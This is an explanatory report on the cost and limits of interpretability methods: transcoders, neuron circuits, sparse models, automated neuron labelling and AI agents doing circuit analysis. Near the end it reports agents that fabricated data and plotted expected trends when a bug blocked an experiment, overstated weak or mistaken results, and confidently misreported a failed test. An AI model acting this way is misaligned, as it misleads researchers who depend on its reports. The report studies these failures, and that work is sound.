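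The error also varies by layer, so the average of 27 per cent understates it in the middle of the model. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B the same number of active features, the share of variation left unexplained was 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19 and under 4 per cent in the last. Letting the software move active features to the difficult layers reduced the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

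Adding features reduces the error, but by less and less. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gains in the completeness of their graphs as large but diminishing. Zhuo and colleagues report that the error follows scaling laws, both in the number of features and in the number active at once. Such laws are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were a quarter, for example, halving the error would take about 250 times as many features.

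Rare concepts are one reason. The number of active features per token stays fairly small, so in a larger dictionary each feature must fire less often:

average tokens between firings = number of features ÷ active features per token

Gemma Scope includes a series of SAEs for the same place in Gemma 2 9B, each with about 50 active features per token. The average feature fires once every 330 tokens in the SAE with 16,384 features and once every 10,500 tokens in the one with 524,288. In the 30-million-feature dictionary for Haiku, the average feature fires about once every 128,000 tokens.

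A feature that fires half as often needs twice as much text to provide the same number of examples. Doubling the dictionary therefore means roughly doubling the training text, which multiplies the compute by about four. Ameisen and colleagues increased the text slightly less than proportionally. Many concepts are far rarer than average, and one that comes up once every 100 million tokens would appear only ten times in the 1-billion-token run for Gemma 2 2B. This matters for safety because researchers may be looking for behaviour that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

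Some of the extra features represent new concepts, while others are narrower versions of old features, like the separate features for the two kinds of bank. Researchers call this narrowing feature splitting. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the pressure to use few features at a time may encourage it, because giving a common combination of concepts its own feature reduces the number of active features. It is unclear whether splitting helps or hurts an analyst, since the narrower features are more precise but there are more of them to read and label. Small dictionaries also miss some features completely, and nobody has a good measure of how many they miss or how much those features matter.

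A dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately does not necessarily represent the model's computation more faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to activations in the original model and in the version built from the CLT. One layer later, the effects in the two versions pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew with each layer. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an effect and worse still at predicting its size. The researchers suspect that the errors in size come from a simplification in how they treat the scaling factors that keep activations within a normal range. If so, better software might fix part of the problem, but more features would not.

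When the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all of that model's MLPs, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Attribution graphs avoid the mismatch only by including error nodes.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

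Feature dictionaries are imperfect and take a lot of computing to build, so one alternative is to go back to studying neurons. Researchers mostly gave up on this because individual neurons respond to unrelated things, and early comparisons supported that decision. *RelP* (2025) reports that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, about 100 SAE features account for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while roughly 1,500 neurons are needed to explain half of it.

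Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a much smaller gap in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same kind of task, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. A circuit of around 200 reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and taking those neurons out removed almost all of that preference.

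Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's output, after the MLP has shrunk its expanded list of numbers back to the model's width. They used the expanded list, where each number belongs to one neuron, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which works like attribution patching but treats the attention patterns, the scaling factors and part of each neuron's response as constants for a given prompt. RelP takes one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients took ten.

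The approach takes no computing to set up and has no reconstruction error, because it uses the model's own neurons. It also works on any saved version of a model, including those from the middle of training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses this to follow how subject–verb agreement develops in Pythia-1B. In the finished model, the final circuit has about one six-thousandth of the MLP neurons that the researchers started with and is nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full set. Some neurons strengthen the signal for singular or plural, one attention head carries it to the verb's position, and other neurons turn it into the right verb form. The researchers left out the first MLP at the subject's position because disabling it damages everything the model does.

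The evidence on neurons conflicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on their measures of interpretability and of how much a graph explains. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison ignored neurons below an activity threshold, and that nobody ran the same tracing method on the full set of neurons. Subject–verb agreement is an easy case because it is common and has only two possible answers.

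Arora and colleagues tried a harder question, about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their software returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin", that match the steps found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. People did the sorting, and they already knew what to look for. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Skipping the dictionary saves thousands of GPU-hours per model but leaves more to read for each question.

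### Training models to be sparse

The other alternative is to build models that are easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting most of a model's weights to zero. After every training step, the software keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

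The models are small and write only Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

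An account this complete can predict a model's mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a nested list with two brackets. Its circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model use only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability.

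Gao and colleagues still spent roughly one researcher-day interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. That is about the same as the eight hours estimated for a successful attribution graph, but that day's work covers a whole task and includes checking. Finding each circuit also took 256 automated search runs, because the search settings need tuning separately for every model and task.

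Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held for a model like Gemma 2 9B, training a sparse equivalent would take between 4.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is 200 to 2,000 times the compute for the 120,000-hour CLT. The sparse model would also need more compute each time it ran, whereas a CLT adds nothing to the compute needed to run the original model.

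Part of the penalty comes from hardware. GPUs get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and software can't use these circuits efficiently when zeros are scattered through the blocks. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with these circuits and about 60 trillion without them. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but say that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

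When the researchers widened a model without changing its number of non-zero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that scaling up could produce models that are both capable and interpretable. But so far, nobody has kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Gao and colleagues therefore don't propose to replace the most advanced models. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that also occur in ordinary models. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with small networks that translate between their activations, and limiting the sparse model to a narrow subject such as deception. In early tests on a four-layer model, changing one number in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark as intended.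 A second test, on Python punctuation, had a weaker effect.

As a rule of thumb, training a CLT with about 33 features per layer for each unit of width takes 1 to 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the model, and a model with ten times the parameters needs about 100 times the compute for its CLT. With a dictionary as large as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, training the CLT for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B could take about half as much compute as pretraining. These figures are based on two published estimates for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They cover one training run without software that skips calculations involving zeros, and exclude tuning, storage and labelling. Published CLTs for models of various sizes have left roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the MLPs' output unexplained.

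## The price of labelling neurons and features automatically

A new feature dictionary is a list of unnamed directions, and a model's neurons are unnamed too, so each unit in a circuit needs a description before anyone can read the circuit. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that one of them took six hours to describe 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, or 3.6 minutes per neuron.

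Those descriptions covered only one sign of each neuron. Neurons in this model can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, often in response to different things. One neuron is strongly positive on text about the east coast of the United States and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest. The model has 458,752 neurons, so describing both signs of all of them by hand would take about 55,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work. Choi and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce used software to produce the descriptions for about $21,000.

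### How software writes and scores a label

Their software builds on a method that OpenAI introduced in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text, here about 10 billion tokens of web pages and a million chat conversations, and save the short excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show 10 to 20 of these excerpts to a language model, with the most active tokens marked, and ask what the neuron responds to. Repeat with different excerpts to get 25 candidate descriptions.
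3. Give each candidate to a second language model, called the simulator. Using only the description, it predicts how active the neuron will be on every token of 25 new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations and keep the candidate with the highest score.

Twenty of the new excerpts activate the neuron strongly. The other five are random, which penalises descriptions that are too broad. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

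score = covariance of predicted and actual ÷ (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of actual)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they don't track it at all. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in activation the description accounts for, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. One neuron in the last layer fires on the letters "ab" inside words, in several languages. The candidate that listed fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Another, which mentioned technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01, and none of the other three scored above 0.28. Generating more candidates raises the average best score, but with diminishing returns. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the describing model,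 GPT-4o mini, on the best descriptions. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned version did as well as the original would have done with 150.

The same process works for sparse autoencoder features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, released open software for it, with five scoring methods that take less computing than simulation. One method changes a feature and scores how interpretable the effects are. It accounts for some features that the other methods miss, presumably because the effects of those features are easier to describe than the inputs that activate them.

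### The price per label

For Llama 3.1 8B, the describing model read 50.8 billion tokens and wrote 0.6 billion, which cost $15,951, or about 31 cents per million tokens. Scoring took 2,891 hours on A100 GPUs and cost $5,174. Together, the two steps cost 4.6 cents per neuron, or 2.3 cents for each sign of its activation (positive or negative).

Most of the money went on having 25 candidate descriptions to choose from. A single unscored description of each sign would have cost about 0.14 cents per neuron. Neither figure includes the search for excerpts, but running an 8-billion-parameter model over 10 billion tokens takes only about 90 hours on an H100 running at half its peak speed.

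The table applies these rates to two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, whose activations Goodfire recorded. Kimi K2 Thinking has 60 expert layers, each with 385 experts of 2,048 neurons. Of the costs, only the $21,000 was actually billed.

| Model | MLP neurons | One unscored label per sign | Best of 25, scored | One person, full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | $640 | $21,000 | 28 years |
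| Gemma 3 27B | 1.33 million | $1,900 | $61,000 | 80 years |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 47 million | $66,000 | $2.2 million | 2,800 years |

The price depends heavily on which model writes the labels. The $2.2 million for Kimi K2 Thinking would rise to $17 million if the labelling model's tokens cost ten times what Transluce paid. It would fall only to $0.7 million if they cost a tenth as much, because scoring would then make up three-quarters of the bill.

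Feature activations in a dictionary are never negative, so each feature needs only one description. Labelling the 30 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $690,000 at 2.3 cents each.

An analyst with a few questions doesn't need all these labels. Labelling both signs of the 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the Dallas question would cost about $12. Labelling every neuron in Gemma 3 27B would cost as much as labelling over 5,000 circuits of that size, even if no two circuits shared a neuron. The advantage of a complete set is that people can search for neurons by meaning, as they can in Transluce's database, without knowing in advance which ones matter.

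### How the number of labels grows

In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the number of neurons in each layer is usually a fixed multiple of the model's width. The total number of neurons therefore grows as width × depth, while the parameter count grows as width² × depth. If width and depth grow at the same rate, neurons grow as the square of the width and parameters as its cube, so the number of neurons is proportional to the two-thirds power of the parameter count. A model with ten times the parameters then has about 4.6 times as many neurons and about 22 times as many pairs of neurons. Feature dictionaries grow in the same way, but with 33 features per unit of width, they have about eight times as many features as a typical MLP has neurons.

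inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, provides a check on this rule. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 27 billion parameters, the number of neurons grows 36-fold. The rule predicts 22-fold for a hundredfold increase in parameters. But most of the smallest model's parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers, which contains no neurons. Without those tables, the larger model has roughly 250 times as many parameters, and the prediction is about 40-fold.

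The two-thirds rule fails when the shape of the model changes. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-2 XL but only 1.5 times as many neurons, because it is wider and has 32 layers instead of 48. Mixture-of-experts models have more neurons than the rule predicts, because adding experts of the same size increases neurons in proportion to parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking has about 37 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B and 35 times as many neurons, while the rule predicts 11 times as many.

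Falling prices may more than offset this growth. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of labels fell at the same rate, seven months would offset the cost of the extra neurons in a dense model with ten times the parameters, and 11 months would offset the cost of ten times as many neurons. Over the 26 months from October 2024 to December 2026, the price would fall about 260-fold, cutting the cost of labelling Kimi K2 Thinking from $2.2 million to about $8,400. This extrapolation is optimistic, because answering benchmark questions is a different task from labelling and nobody has published a cost that low.

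Labelling combinations of neurons would cost far more than labelling neurons individually. Gemma 3 27B has nearly 900 billion pairs of neurons, so describing them all at 4.6 cents each would cost about $41 billion. Even if the price fell 260-fold, the total would be $160 million. Most pairs probably have no joint function worth describing, but an analyst would need a way to identify those that do.

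### What a good score leaves out

In Transluce's test on 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The human annotator could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the software tried 25. The software was therefore better at getting a high score on this test, which is somewhat different from being better at explaining neurons.

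The scores also depend on the simulator. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on automated descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. When they used an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead, the same automated descriptions scored 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. They warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person, and give higher scores to descriptions that use that wording.

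A more basic limitation is that both the descriptions and the tests focus on a neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues found cases where a behaviour depended on weaker activations, which the label may not cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Labels of this kind describe what makes a neuron fire but give little information about its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John" in response to questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of the neuron doesn't mention John, so an analyst who relied on it would have no reason to connect the neuron with either answer.

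A sensible label doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. Text has structure of its own, and a network with random weights may preserve much of it. A dictionary trained on that network's activations can therefore contain features that look meaningful, so researchers need to compare feature scores from trained models with those from untrained ones.

Free-text descriptions can be vague or inconsistent and may need relabelling by hand, according to *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests labels that software writes in a structured language instead. These were as accurate as free text, but shorter and more consistent, which makes large numbers of them easier to compare.

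Newer methods test a label before accepting it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an AI agent propose competing descriptions and write prompts to tell them apart, which produced better labels than writing them in one attempt. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and describes each one. A version without the refinement step found an average of about five meanings per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Both approaches need more calls to a language model for each neuron, so some of the savings from cheaper tokens will probably be spent on better labels.

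Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran harder tests of agent-written descriptions on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In one test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair, though only where the neuron was strongly active. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

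In their test, a language model given a neuron's description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. This is less impressive than it sounds if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires on one passage in 1,000, and the model is equally accurate on passages that activate it and passages that don't. In a million passages, the model would pick out 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron, along with about 50,000 that don't.

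Automated labels can be useful even when they are imperfect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Are most neurons already understandable?

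Better software can't give neurons short, accurate labels if they respond to a jumble of unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that most neurons don't respond this way. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project and now works at Goodfire. He had also helped find one of the best-known examples of a polysemantic neuron, one that appears to respond to unrelated things. It fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image model, and he now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

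Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to do several jobs began with one and picked up related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view, superposition is mostly the wrong explanation, and researchers can study neurons directly without training a dictionary first.

Cammarata also argues that larger models are easier to interpret. In image models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, he found that a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars. In a later passage, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he writes that bigger modern networks in general learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If so, each label would become easier to write as the number of labels grew.

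Cammarata's numbers suggest remarkable progress since 2023, but they measure different things. The figure for the 500 sampled neurons comes from the *Hindustan Times* article "AI models may not be so opaque after all".

| Share | Model | Sample | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A high enough score for the description |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
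| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits of neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

OpenAI's 2023 study used GPT-4 both to describe neurons and to predict their activations from those descriptions. The average score was 0.151, and 1.7 per cent of neurons had descriptions that scored above 0.7. A neuron could fall short of that threshold because it was incoherent, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good description. The 2026 figures are judgements about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can meet that standard even if no one has a description that accurately predicts its activations.

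The 1.7 and 70 per cent figures come from the same model. Sampling only 500 neurons adds an error of about four percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from changes in the test and the tools. Between the 70 and 90 per cent figures, the model also changes, and so does the unit, from neurons to poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different function for each sign would count as two successes.

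Cammarata writes that the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing, and that readers should treat it as a rough guide. In the smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, at least when strongly active. Shone and Dunlap offer some independent support from studying what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This is a narrower claim, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

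Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose and several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, which would be true even if the 90 per cent figure were exactly right. The Hindustan Times article illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan, and checking combinations would mean examining the 900 billion pairs.

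Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, with two poles per neuron, so that is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles. These may matter more than the rest to someone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

The inneratom-ai study tested whether larger models are simpler to interpret. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on every token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as model size increased, but the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in the other dense families.

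| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take 79 hours, for a single token. An analyst with a specific question can use far fewer, but a complete account of what the model is doing gets longer as the model grows, even if every label is easy to read. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent neatness of the neurons came from the routing step, which had already grouped similar tokens. The study did not test the labels themselves, so Cammarata's 90 per cent figure has still not been independently checked.

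As a rule of thumb, automated labelling costs between 0.14 and 4.6 cents per neuron at 2024 prices. The lower price is for one unscored description each of the neuron's positive and negative activations, and the higher price is for the best of 25 descriptions of each. Both prices come from one published bill, for an 8-billion-parameter model. They cover describing what makes each neuron fire strongly, but not weaker activations, combinations of neurons or any test of how the neuron affects the model's output. A dense model with ten times the parameters needs about 4.6 times as many labels, while a mixture-of-experts model that grows tenfold by adding experts needs about ten times as many.

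## Trials of AI agents in the analyst's role

Once the features in a graph are labelled, someone still has to group them, work out what each group does and test that explanation on the model. Since 2025, researchers have been using language models for these steps, as well as agents, which are language models that can run code and decide what to do next based on the results.

### Grouping features into supernodes

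An expert takes one to two hours to annotate an attribution graph by hand. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, do it for between 5 and 60 cents.

GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. It adds the remaining features in batches of 50, and a final pass merges supernodes that mean the same thing. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of features. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs 5 cents, and one with about 585 costs 60 cents.

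Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model wrote a description of each supernode, and a second model used that description in two tests. In one, the second model had to pick the supernode's feature from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

| Who formed the groups | Features grouped per graph | Finding the feature (chance 10%) | Finding the texts (chance 50%) |
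|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 67% | 82% |
| Software, top 50 features only | 27 | 81% | 82% |
| Software, all features | 208 | 93% | 83% |
| Random grouping | – | 22% | 55% |

The first test favours the software because the software formed its groups from feature descriptions. On the second test, which uses real text, people and software did about equally well. Neither test changes anything in the model.

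In a further trial, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, each with an unnamed state or country as the middle step. The software produced a supernode for that step in 97 cases. In two others it missed a relevant feature, and in the last the pruned graph contained no relevant feature. Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. But the researchers knew what the middle step should be, so they could easily recognise a good grouping. On arithmetic questions, the software's labels were too coarse to show how the model works out the answer. A human analyst would use each feature's position and connections in the graph, which the software ignores.

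Patel and colleagues also tried searching without a question in mind. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, and read ten selected using those ratings. Two were worth reporting. In one, the model continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The text doesn't mention water, but features for rivers and streams are active, and the model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Annotating the 1,000 graphs would cost about $50 at 5 cents each, while doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The trial doesn't show how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting.

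Birardi's probe prompting, from November 2025, groups features by how they behave instead of how a language model describes them. A language model suggests concepts that might matter for a prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and a person approves the list. The software then runs the model on a short probe for each concept, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and records where each feature is most active. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" joins the "Texas" supernode, and one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" joins "Say (Austin)". The method can correct a bad label. The probes linked one feature to Texas, although an automatic description had called it "AssemblyCulture". The text that activated it most was a Texas government document.

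On five prompts, the features in Birardi's supernodes had an average completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the whole pruned graphs. A stricter score, which measures the share of influence that travels from input to output entirely through features, was 0.54 for the supernode features and 0.70 for the whole graphs. Both scores depend on which features the analyst keeps and hardly at all on how the software groups them, so they provide little evidence about the supernodes themselves. Birardi had not yet tested the groups by intervention. All the prompts were short and factual and were run on Gemma-2 2B, and the thresholds may not suit other models. When Birardi used English probes on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the method produced no valid groups. French probes and some manual adjustment improved the result.

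### Agents that test their own explanations

An agent can go beyond grouping, which is one step of an analysis, and attempt the whole cycle of looking, guessing and testing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also let their agent choose which features to study, by writing sets of prompts and retrieving the features that best distinguished the sets.

Grading such agents is hard without knowing the right answer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. Their agent, HyVE, receives the components of a circuit and must explain what each one does and what the circuit computes.

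One of these models outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HyVE found that the first MLP's output differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and hypothesized that this MLP detects "x". It planned to test this by swapping the MLP's activations between the two kinds of token and checking whether the model's output changed accordingly. When a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three per component.

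| Model running HyVE | Chose the right type of role | Described the whole task correctly | Code that ran without errors | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 7 GPU-minutes |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common one would have scored 44 per cent. Written descriptions of the components scored worse, and their highest average was 0.59 out of 1.

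Testing was the weak point. The three commercial models nearly always based their guesses on what they had observed, but their tests often covered only part of a guess, or the code failed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code crashed about half the time. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude and 3 with GPT-5.4, so most of the correct answers were good first guesses.

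A high score is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent can work out a circuit's task without examining the model. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model as HyVE. It described the whole task correctly in 77 per cent of cases, as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model under study in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it only observed activations, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

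Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on a circuit in Llama-3 8B that adds three numbers. The ten components to be described included four that seem to carry the answer but make almost no difference when removed. Claude described eight of the ten correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had been best at describing whole tasks in the small models, described only one correctly, mostly because it treated signs of the answer in a component as proof that the component was producing it. Claude first guessed that one attention head carried the third number to the end of the prompt. Removing the head had no effect, so Claude proposed that it was a backup, then confirmed this by removing it together with two other heads. Backup heads had also complicated the hand-traced circuit for indirect objects.

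Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, judged an AI agent's explanations against those of human analysts. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits, ranging from 8 attention heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the experts', though seldom completely. A single request to the same model, with a fixed set of experimental results attached, did about as well.

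Haklay and colleagues concluded that agreement with experts was a poor measure. Experts can be wrong. In one published circuit, they had labelled a head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The agent may also know the published answer. When asked directly, Claude recited the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the positions of individual heads. To see how much this mattered, the researchers mixed shuffled data into the agent's experimental results. Its accuracy held up until the shuffled share passed about 70 per cent, then dropped sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance, but it may still have helped.

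### Longer research tasks

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using agents for interpretability experiments. In one trial, an agent received a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder and the *E. coli* genome, with instructions to find interesting features. It found one that responds to ribosomal RNA genes. Human researchers had already reported this feature in a paper on the model.

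Goodfire complains mainly that agents are too optimistic. When a bug blocked an experiment, some made up data and plotted the trend they expected. Some described weak results as meaningful, and some mistook an impossible 100 per cent accuracy, caused by an error, for a breakthrough. Software developers can catch many mistakes by running tests, but researchers seldom have an equivalent check. Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck.

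A clear numerical target helps AI agents. In the 2026 post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders on a synthetic benchmark with 16,000 known features. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Each experiment took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 after another day's work. This matched probes trained on the right answers, which the researcher had not thought possible.

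The researcher suggested some of the changes, and Claude found others in existing code. But Claude came up with one of the most original changes by itself, adapting a 2010 method the researcher had never heard of. The method estimates which features are active, checks what the estimate fails to explain, and corrects it. Claude also made the opposite mistake to Goodfire's false breakthroughs. It confidently reported that an idea didn't work when a bug had kept the experiment from testing it.

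It isn't clear that the improvements carry over to real language models, and the 2010 method seemed to fail on them at its original setting. Properly evaluating one change on a language model can cost over $1,000, because the benchmark is noisy and each comparison needs several training runs. In that project, checking an idea cost far more than producing it. A commenter on the post warned that agents try so many ideas that some of the apparent improvements are probably luck.

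Evidence from outside interpretability also depends on how easy the results are to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that models can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best public models in March 2025, that was about one hour. METR has since reported rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and says they are getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark as a success or a failure, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work.

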